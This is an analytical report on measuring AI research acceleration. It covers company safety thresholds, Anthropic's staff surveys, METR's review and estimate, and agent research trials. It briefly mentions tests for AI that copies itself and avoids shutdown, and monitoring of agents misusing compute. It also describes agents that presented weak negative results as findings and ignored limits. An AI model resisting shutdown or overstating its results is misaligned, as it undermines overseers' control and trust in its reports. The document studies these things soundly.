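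They first agreed to define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. They then agreed that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that the world wouldn't be normal if it arrived within a decade. They expect that when AI automates part of AI research, something else will become the bottleneck, so research will speed up "but not dramatically so". They don't say how large a speed-up (k) would be dramatic, so METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed could fit their prediction or contradict it.

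All five thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might outscore the best humans on nearly every existing benchmark, including RE-Bench. They also wouldn't have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They disagreed about what the benchmark scores would mean. Kapoor and Narayanan think such tests are poor measures of the jobs they are supposed to represent, and expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but considers it smaller, and treats RE-Bench as important evidence of how close AI research is to automation.

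The signatories agreed on little about dates, and even that agreement doesn't seem to have lasted. They thought strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, but Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, while Kapoor and Narayanan didn't expect it any time soon. By late 2026, Lifland and colleagues were forecasting that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would arrive in 2027. That is hard to reconcile with the signatories' expectation, in their joint statement, that the world in early 2029 would look basically as it did in 2025.

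Their agreement about policy depended much less on dates. Both sides wanted outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments that could follow what AI companies are doing. They also agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, though only one side thought an intelligence explosion likely.

### Two thresholds from a two-day workshop

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes another group that agreed on thresholds, this time specifically for AI research. The group met at a workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and policymaking. Unlike the signatories of the joint statement, they weren't declared opponents, so their agreement is less striking, but they produced more exact definitions.

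A company reaches Threshold One, at which AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering", when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. This is a lower bar than it sounds, because it requires a labour uplift of only about 2. At that uplift, giving up AI halves the lab's effective labour, and so does laying off half the staff if those who remain keep the same uplift. With the number of chips fixed, the formula for labour and computing power converts an uplift of 2 into an acceleration of 1.4 times if a is 0.5 and only 1.15 times if a is 0.2. If Thomas Kwa is right that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, the company has probably crossed this threshold already.

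Threshold Two concerns AI that can rapidly improve itself or other AI, for example within a year, to the point of catastrophe, meaning the disruption of key government institutions or the deaths of tens of millions of people. The AI must be able to do this with help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, which is a generous limit for "little compute".

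The participants also agreed on safeguards. By Threshold One, companies should understand how their AI is trained and tested, and be able to detect agents misusing computing power. By Threshold Two, they should tell their governments quickly about new catastrophic risks and be able to protect their software from theft.

For Threshold One, Clymer and colleagues suggest watching how much code AI writes, whether it can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how useful staff find it. They think the same signs may apply to Threshold Two, and add the pace of algorithmic progress, controlled trials of how much AI helps staff, and scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. But they propose no specific metric for Threshold Two, because a company might see AI improving itself without knowing whether the trend would continue. They are highly uncertain whether AI will improve itself that rapidly,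 and give no probability. They describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

### Can opponents agree on a measure before its meaning?

These projects give some support to the idea that opponents can agree on what to measure before they agree on what it means:

| Project | Definitions | What to measure | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Shared definition of catastrophe | Shared list of questions, few of them important to both sides | 0.12% against 20% |
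| Saeri and colleagues | Supplied by the organisers | Supplied by the organisers | Sharp disagreement about catastrophes |
| Asterisk's joint statement | Shared definition of strong AGI | Still working on measures that would separate the two views | Similar near-term forecasts, different long-term ones |
| Clymer and colleagues | Two shared thresholds | Possible indicators for both thresholds, but no specific metric for Threshold Two | No shared probability |

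The experts found it easier to agree on definitions than on measures, especially for the questions that mattered most. The signatories of the joint statement could all accept that AI would probably master RE-Bench, partly because Kapoor and Narayanan didn't think much would follow from it. A measure that both sides accept because neither expects the result to count against them won't resolve their disagreement. METR's test for AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown is more useful, since either result should move one side at least slightly towards the other.

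Opponents also don't need to agree on what a result means, as long as each writes down beforehand what it would mean for them. Participants in the 2023 project did this by giving one probability if the answer was yes and another if it was no. A respondent to Isch and colleagues' survey likewise advised collaborators to record their predictions and conditional beliefs. People can still explain away a result afterwards, as supporters of both theories of consciousness did, but others can compare that explanation with what those people wrote before they knew the result.

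## How do AI companies decide whether a threshold has been reached?

In practice, the company that built a model decides whether it has reached a threshold in the company's safety policy. Someone has to decide because these thresholds are supposed to have consequences. Clymer and colleagues, by contrast, could call their thresholds communication tools because nothing had to happen when a company crossed one.

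### What the thresholds name

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have thresholds for AI research automation, none of which is a benchmark score. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July gives two ways to reach its threshold. The first is that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is "dramatic acceleration", which means that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

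OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels. A model reaches "High" when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" when it is a superhuman research scientist, or when OpenAI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep that up for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one level for accelerating AI research and another for automating it.

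| Company and level | Ability | Acceleration | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Replace all research scientists and engineers | 2 times | Fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much |
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Match a mid-career engineer assisting each researcher | None | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Superhuman research scientist | 5 times | Progress in 2024 |
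| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | None | About 2 times | Progress in 2020–2024 |
| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | None | Human teams |

A lab that had tripled its rate of progress would therefore have passed two of these acceleration thresholds but be well short of the third. The baselines also matter, because progress sped up once models could reason step by step. Doubling the 2020–2024 rate is thus easier than doubling the fastest rate before AI contributed much.

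Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the speed of progress, is also harder to reach than it may sound. If computing power and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain per year, effective compute grows ninefold per year. Doubling that speed means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy had no threshold for AI research. The company added one in October 2024, for AI that could significantly advance AI development. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they might miss new dangers or trigger too early. Instead, it had to argue that its models were far enough from each threshold. In March 2025 it split the research threshold in two, one for fully automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatic acceleration.

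Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of April 2026 no longer included the entry-level threshold. It required AI either to replace the whole research staff or to double the speed of progress relative to what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. In July the company kept both criteria but added a second comparison for the doubling, with the fastest progress it had sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. The trend must also now seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration, whereas before it was enough that it "could lead to" it.

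Both changes make the threshold harder to reach. Suppose a shortage of chips would have halved the speed of progress, but help from AI keeps the speed unchanged. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, which could have met the April threshold. It doesn't meet the July threshold, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and progress at a steady speed might not accelerate.

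That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, and a past rate of progress is easier to check than a guess about what the rate would be without AI. But a lab in this position would depend on AI for half its progress, and could speed up sharply once it got more chips. A company that changes a threshold as it gets close to it also invites suspicion, even when its reasons are good. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

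### Who decides, and what happens next

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the company concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and also removes important information from the public report. If the company wrongly concludes that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, the policy doesn't require an outside review. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to ask for a review anyway. It did not do so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

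Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, but stated that it wasn't verifying compliance with any threshold in the company's policies.

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop development. The company plans ambitious security projects, detailed logging of its AI development and regular checks of its models' behaviour. It commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model. Until February 2026, its policy was to put the required safeguards in place regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses alone, the least careful developers will set the pace of development.

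### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk from automated AI research "very low" and described Claude Opus 4.6 as "far from" able to automate that research fully. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, and 11 of 16 people chose it.

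Anthropic contacted those five again and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, and expected it to correct the report.

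METR considered the scale a significant problem. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, all 16 would have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result, even though 40% is far from "very low". METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

It also doubted that employees can judge how AI affects their work, because the developers in its 2025 trial had been so wrong about their own speed. The employees' task here was even harder, since they had to estimate how good the model might become with better tools.

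METR rated the remaining problems with the survey as minor:

- The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter set of safeguards at stake, and its introduction told staff that their answers would help rule this in or out. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.
- People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups, which gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure.
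- Sixteen is a small sample. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random, there would be about a one in twenty chance of finding no dissenters when a sixth of the staff disagreed.

Anthropic's argument also had a gap. A model that can't replace an entry-level researcher can't replace the whole staff either, but it might still speed up research dramatically. METR gives the example of AI that does all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction.

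METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own measurements of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating an important field of research. Some of this evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. The decision appears to have been right, but the published case for it was weak.

The review had limits. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it requested no redactions. METR began work on 6 March and delivered the final versions on 27 April, long after the release.

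### Were Anthropic's staff four times as productive?

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next big model, Claude Mythos Preview. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Nobody thought so of Opus 4.6, according to Todd.

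That comparison makes the change look bigger than it was. Anthropic got the zero for Opus 4.6 only after following up with participants, and it suspected that further discussion would lower the Mythos numbers too. In their first answers, five of 16 participants gave Opus 4.6 a serious chance, and at most five of 18 gave Mythos one. The surveys therefore don't show that staff became more convinced, even though Mythos was clearly the stronger model.

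Self-reported productivity did rise. In February, staff estimated how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them, and the median answer was 2 times and the mean 2.5 times. For Mythos Preview, the geometric mean was 4 times. A geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary mean of the same numbers, so the different type of average doesn't explain the rise from 2.5 to 4.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected that nobody outside the company knew what "4 times" meant. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several meanings. The figure could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, even if much of that work had little value. It could also mean that AI is worth as much as a staff four times the size, or that AI now does three quarters of the work. Or it could mean a labour uplift of 4,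 which would have to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding.

Greenblatt estimated the labour uplift at about 1.55, and expected an automated coder in four years. With an uplift of 4, Greenblatt would have expected one in 1.3 years, so the size of the uplift may be a crux of the disagreement. Greenblatt also guessed that some Anthropic employees would lengthen their timelines if they learned that the uplift was lower than they thought.

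The two sides also disagreed about how uplift affects progress. Greenblatt assumes that better algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and bigger training runs for the rest, and that AI research labour speeds up only the first part:

speed of AI progress = 2/3 × (labour uplift)^a + 1/3

Greenblatt's best guess for a is 0.55. At that value, an uplift of 4 makes progress about 1.75 times as fast, and an uplift of 5.3 makes it twice as fast. Greenblatt considers values of a from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling the speed of progress would take an uplift of 21 if a is 0.3, or 3.7 if a is 0.7. Anthropic thought that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40, which matches this formula only if a is about 0.25.

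The staff's own answers would already have put Anthropic over its threshold at one end of Greenblatt's range, but far below it at Anthropic's figure. Even a perfect survey of productivity couldn't have resolved this difference, because Anthropic hadn't published the model it used to convert uplift into progress. Greenblatt asked the company to publish the model or have outsiders review it.

Anthropic also argued that earlier models had helped to build Mythos, so any acceleration visible in Mythos's scores was due to them and didn't show that Mythos itself was dangerous. Greenblatt replied that this reasoning was backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

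By October, staff reported a 12-fold speed-up from the best internal model in informal Slack emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra finds the 12-fold figure surprisingly plausible. If progress is now twice as fast, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter about equally, that requires AI to speed up labour four- to nine-fold. Cotra raises this to about ten-fold because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. But this calculation assumes that progress has doubled, so it can't be evidence that it has.

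The sceptics' own forecasts haven't been especially accurate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, whereas METR estimated the total acceleration at about 2. The staff probably exaggerated how productive they were in the spring, but they were right that something was changing quickly.

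### Just under two

In August, Anthropic published another risk report, covering its models as of 15 July, a week after the new threshold took effect. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration in automated research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

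The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

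"Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore a best guess that could easily have been wrong. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR published this on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the report covered. The same week, Anthropic's statement to investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration became public. Companies have legal reasons to mention every serious risk in such a filing, so the wording may be partly legal caution. Still, within three months the company had gone from saying publicly that it had not yet met the threshold to saying that it might do so imminently, while Cotra thought it already had. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic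 co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly by how much.

### What a structured method would have added

Several steps of the methods described earlier were missing from the Opus 4.6 survey, and most of them are cheap:

| Step | Found in | What Anthropic did | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make sure that everyone understands the question before answering | IDEA | Discovered misunderstandings afterwards, and only among the five | A trial of the wording and an hour's discussion |
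| Ask for numbers | IDEA, Cooke's model | Put everything from 0% to 50% in one answer | Almost nothing |
| Show everyone the anonymous answers | Delphi, IDEA | Sent direct messages to five people | A one-page summary |
| Let everyone answer again in private | Delphi, IDEA | Reconsidered only the five worrying answers | A few minutes each |
| Test the participants on seed questions | Cooke's model | No seed questions reported | Ten or more good questions, and a wait for the answers |

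Following up with only five people matters more than METR's "minor" rating suggests, because correcting mistakes in only one direction creates a bias even when nobody applies any pressure. Suppose three employees imagined too easy a threshold and answered "likely", while three others imagined too hard a threshold and answered "unlikely". If the company talks only to the first three, the number of "likely" answers drops from three to zero. If it talks to everyone, the number stays at three because the other three change their answers to "likely".

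Seed questions would take more work, but an AI company has unusually good material for them. It could ask staff to predict the next model's score on its internal capabilities index, or how long a set of tasks would take colleagues without AI, and then compare the predictions with the results. With such questions, METR and Anthropic could have checked how well calibrated these 16 people were, instead of inferring it from a trial of other developers. Cooke's model works best with quantities, so the main question would also have to be about a quantity, such as the share of an entry-level researcher's tasks that the model will complete alone in three months.

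The Cybench workshop took two hours. A session of that length for 16 employees would take 32 hours of staff time plus preparation, which is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. The companies could reasonably object that they don't have time, since the Great Barrier Reef study took five weeks and Mythos arrived only two months after Opus 4.6, but most of those five weeks were spent on email.

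AI companies could also say that only their own staff know the unreleased models, and that a panel of outsiders would be guessing. That's a good reason to include staff, but not to let the company run the survey and summarise the results. Greenblatt suggests that a third party interview employees and managers in the same way at every AI company. Greenblatt would rather hear from people who have thought hard about what uplift means than from a random sample. This fits the IDEA protocol's emphasis on clarifying definitions, but it could favour people who already have strong views about AI timelines.

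Anthropic's best defence is that the survey was only one of its inputs and that its conclusion about Opus 4.6 was correct. The company also gave METR results from its capabilities index and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful. A crude survey may be good enough when a model is far from a threshold, but this defence no longer works when the company's own estimate is just under the threshold of 2. Anthropic seems to have expected this, since it warned after the Opus 4.6 survey that such assessments would become "substantially more ambiguous".

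## Can the speed-up of AI research be measured directly?

An outside group can measure how fast a company's models are improving, compare that with an earlier period, and estimate how much of the difference AI caused, instead of asking staff how much AI helps them. Once people accept the measure of progress, comparing the two rates is mostly arithmetic, but estimating AI's contribution is much harder because nobody can observe the same company doing the same year of research without AI.

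METR attempted both in its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR estimated the speed-up. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

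According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports that the index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards.

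METR's estimate of the acceleration depends on how one does the analysis:

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes 1, which would mean no acceleration, but it takes the choices made in the main analysis as given. Some of those choices concern how hard the benchmark questions are, which any index of this kind has to estimate. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so comparisons between the newest models depend largely on a few hard questions. Assuming that those questions are harder makes the newest models look further ahead, while assuming that they are easier can remove much of the acceleration.

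METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make comparisons with other companies' models misleading. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests by contrast that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores. Outsiders can't settle this without the internal test results.

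They also can't see all the models. From the released ones alone, you can argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos Preview arrived, and then continued at the old rate. A single jump could come from training one unusually large model, and would be much less alarming than a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models make this hard to argue. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

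### How much of the acceleration did AI cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It reached this estimate partly by considering other explanations, including changes in training compute, hiring, data and algorithms. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The arrival of models that reason step by step, which Epoch AI credited with an earlier acceleration, isn't a good explanation either, because it happened during METR's baseline period.

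Ruling out causes always leaves some of the speed-up unexplained, so METR had to judge how much of the remainder was due to AI to arrive at a figure like 80%. Non-AI factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025, and METR thinks AI's share has grown since. The 80% therefore applies to October 2026, while the index measures average progress over the whole year, so multiplying the two gives only a rough idea of AI's effect. Lifland and colleagues estimate that effect at 1.7 times the historical rate, which is about what you get by adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the historical rate of 1.

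The public has to take most of this on trust. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR could still announce its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

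The redacted evidence doesn't prove the case, because much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check that finding because Anthropic removed the analysis.

There are also reasons to be careful about METR's independence. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not reached any conclusion, so there's no sign that Anthropic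 was suppressing a bad result, but METR is in a weak position if it can't insist on a check.

Even with these problems, METR's assessment is much better evidence than a staff survey. Based on it, Anthropic's scores on well-specified tasks have probably been rising faster. But any estimate of how much of this AI caused, whether 80% or 40%, still depends on the judgment of a few people who have seen data that nobody else can examine.

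### From twofold progress to tenfold labour

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. She reached the tenfold labour uplift mentioned earlier by working back from a doubling in the pace of progress, and each step needs an assumption that a sceptic could reject.

The calculation first treats the doubling as a doubling in the growth of effective compute. This assumes that a point on the index represents about the same amount of progress in 2026 as in 2024. Someone who thinks AI companies have simply become better at training models for checkable tasks can reject the calculation at this step.

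Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to provide all the extra progress. Suppose that they used to provide a share s of it. To double the total, they must improve m times as fast as before, where

s × m + (1 − s) = 2, so m = 1 + 1/s

If s is two thirds, m is 2.5, and if s is a half, m is 3. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

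Cotra then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so a is 0.5 in the formula given earlier. This makes the necessary labour uplift the square of m, or between 4 and 9. The calculation also assumes that the supply of computing power for experiments hasn't started growing faster. If it has, AI's contribution to labour could be smaller.

The last step, from 4–9 to about 10, allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about the same rate as before. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a normal year of algorithmic progress makes further progress 1.5 times as hard. Six months at 2.5 times the normal speed produces 15 months of progress, nine more than usual, and raises the difficulty by an extra factor of 1.5^0.75, or 1.36. If labour alone has to make up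 the difference, the uplift must rise by a factor of 1.36 squared, from 6.25 to about 11.5. A sceptic could say that AI opens up new kinds of research with plenty of easy ideas left, so less of this correction is needed.

Changing the inputs produces very different answers, even before the correction for harder ideas:

| Change to the calculation | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| None: AI doubles the pace, a is 0.5 | 6.3 to 9 |
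| AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| Total acceleration is 1.3, and AI causes 80% of it | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| AI doubles the pace, but a is 0.3 | 21 to 39 |

The ranges come from varying s between a half and two thirds. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3, so an uplift of about 2 is compatible with its report. The bottom row implies that anyone who thinks chips matter much more than labour must either accept an enormous uplift or doubt that AI has doubled the pace of progress.

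The calculation also works in reverse. If you are sure that AI no more than doubles researchers' effective labour, the same assumptions imply that it makes progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. A sceptic can therefore accept Cotra's argument without accepting a tenfold uplift. If the argument is right, evidence about researchers' daily work is also evidence about the pace of progress, and vice versa.

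Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a "time warp bubble" in which researchers do everything, including reading, thinking and talking, ten times as fast as people outside. By Amdahl's law, an uplift this large is possible only if the tasks AI can't speed up, such as meetings, previously took at most a tenth of researchers' time.

The informal staff polls that gave a figure of 12 are consistent with Cotra's estimate but don't strongly support it. METR notes that surveys have tended to find larger productivity gains from AI than field experiments and similar studies have.

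### What a company could count

Better records of who does what inside AI companies would help with attribution. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose more than a dozen metrics, because they think benchmarks alone may not reflect how companies really use AI. They don't expect any single metric to be enough. These are some of the ones that bear most directly on speed, with reasons why each could mislead:

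| Metric | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Which work AI has taken over, and what still takes human hours | People who run several AI agents at once can't easily say how long each task takes |
| Number of researchers | Whether output rises without more people | A company may keep hiring because AI makes each researcher more valuable |
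| Share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips | Whether computing power is replacing labour | The share also rises if chips get more expensive or training runs get bigger |
| How the company divides its computing power | Whether more of it goes to experiments | A company can label the same work in different ways |
| Trials comparing people and AI | How well each does on the same research tasks | They are expensive, and the tasks may be tidier than real research |

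Chan and colleagues say companies should be able to track headcount, the division of computing power and the capital share fairly easily. They suggest that governments collect sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry totals. This could avoid some of the problem with METR's report, since a regulator could see data that a company doesn't want competitors to have, though someone would still need to interpret the data.

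The paper also covers oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research. Chan and colleagues want companies to record how often they use AI for high-stakes decisions, what they allow AI to do without permission, and how often errors get past human reviewers. If AI's use in important decisions and the number of defects in its work both rose, that would be worrying even if progress hadn't accelerated.

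The amount of code written is the easiest measure to collect, but probably the worst guide to research speed. Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that its eightfold rise in code per engineer was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data on 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the gains didn't fully reach the firms' software output. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck, as reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. AI companies also have to review code, though they may be better at removing such bottlenecks.

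Revenue has a different problem, which is that the combined growth rate of several companies can rise even if none of them speeds up. According to Todd, the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total would have raised the combined rate by itself.

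In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate measures AI's part in research more directly than a count of lines of code does. But Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and supervision can mean anything from a quick approval to a researcher's attention all day.

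The figure also doesn't convert easily into a speed-up. Suppose the 26% is a share of the time the work used to take, that Claude's part now takes no human time, and that AI gives no help with the rest. Research labour would then go only 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold uplift, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast as before. AI does help with that work, and Claude's share had probably grown by October, but most of a tenfold uplift would still have to come from work that Claude wasn't leading in August.

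Several forecasters have extended Anthropic's trend. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it passes half in early 2027 and reaches 100% in early 2028. If it follows an S-shaped curve through the same two figures, it passes 90% by February 2027. Either curve could also flatten if the remaining work is of a different kind.

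### Research with no score to improve

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with clear goals. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research with no fixed metric. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't online. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, additional credit for chips, and full access to a computer and the web. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

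They chose the original authors as reviewers because ordinary peer review is unreliable and people who have spent months on a question are much harder to fool. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A company could also submit many AI-written papers to ordinary peer review and announce only the ones that were accepted.

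The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those of the original authors. But they dismissed these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings.

The two agents also managed the projects badly. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, never fundamentally changed course afterwards, and left more than half of their model credit unspent. They had other AI tools review their papers. These tools identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later found and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents also ignored the limits on paper length.

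A test with a fixed metric would have hidden most of these failures. An agent trying to make a training script faster can time the script to learn whether an idea has worked and when to try something else. In open-ended research, the agent has to decide what would count as a good answer, and these agents were bad at that. Their success at engineering is consistent with rapidly rising AECI scores, but they failed at research, so the scores may not measure everything a researcher does.

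Two papers is a very small sample, though. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and co-author Arvind Narayanan had already argued the sceptics' case, although the team included people from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. A second run of one project, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the first agent's software probably didn't cause the failures.

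The trial's use of older models is a more serious limitation. Anthropic and OpenAI have released considerably stronger ones since the summer, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the trial with newer models. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, includes Claude Fable 5 and uses GPT-6 Astra as an automated judge. In its early experiments, agents often stopped without submitting complete work.

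The trial also tested whether AI can replace researchers, whereas METR's report is about acceleration. An agent that can't tell when a problem is solved may still save a lot of time for a person who can. METR likewise found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Both studies could therefore be right, but they conflict with the most extreme estimates of labour uplift, unless the judgment that agents lack takes researchers very little time.

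### Who changed their forecast?

METR's report was something like a natural experiment, because people with different views of AI progress received the same new estimate on the same day. It wasn't a clean one, because Anthropic's warning to investors about its threshold came out the same week, and we only know the views of people who chose to announce them.

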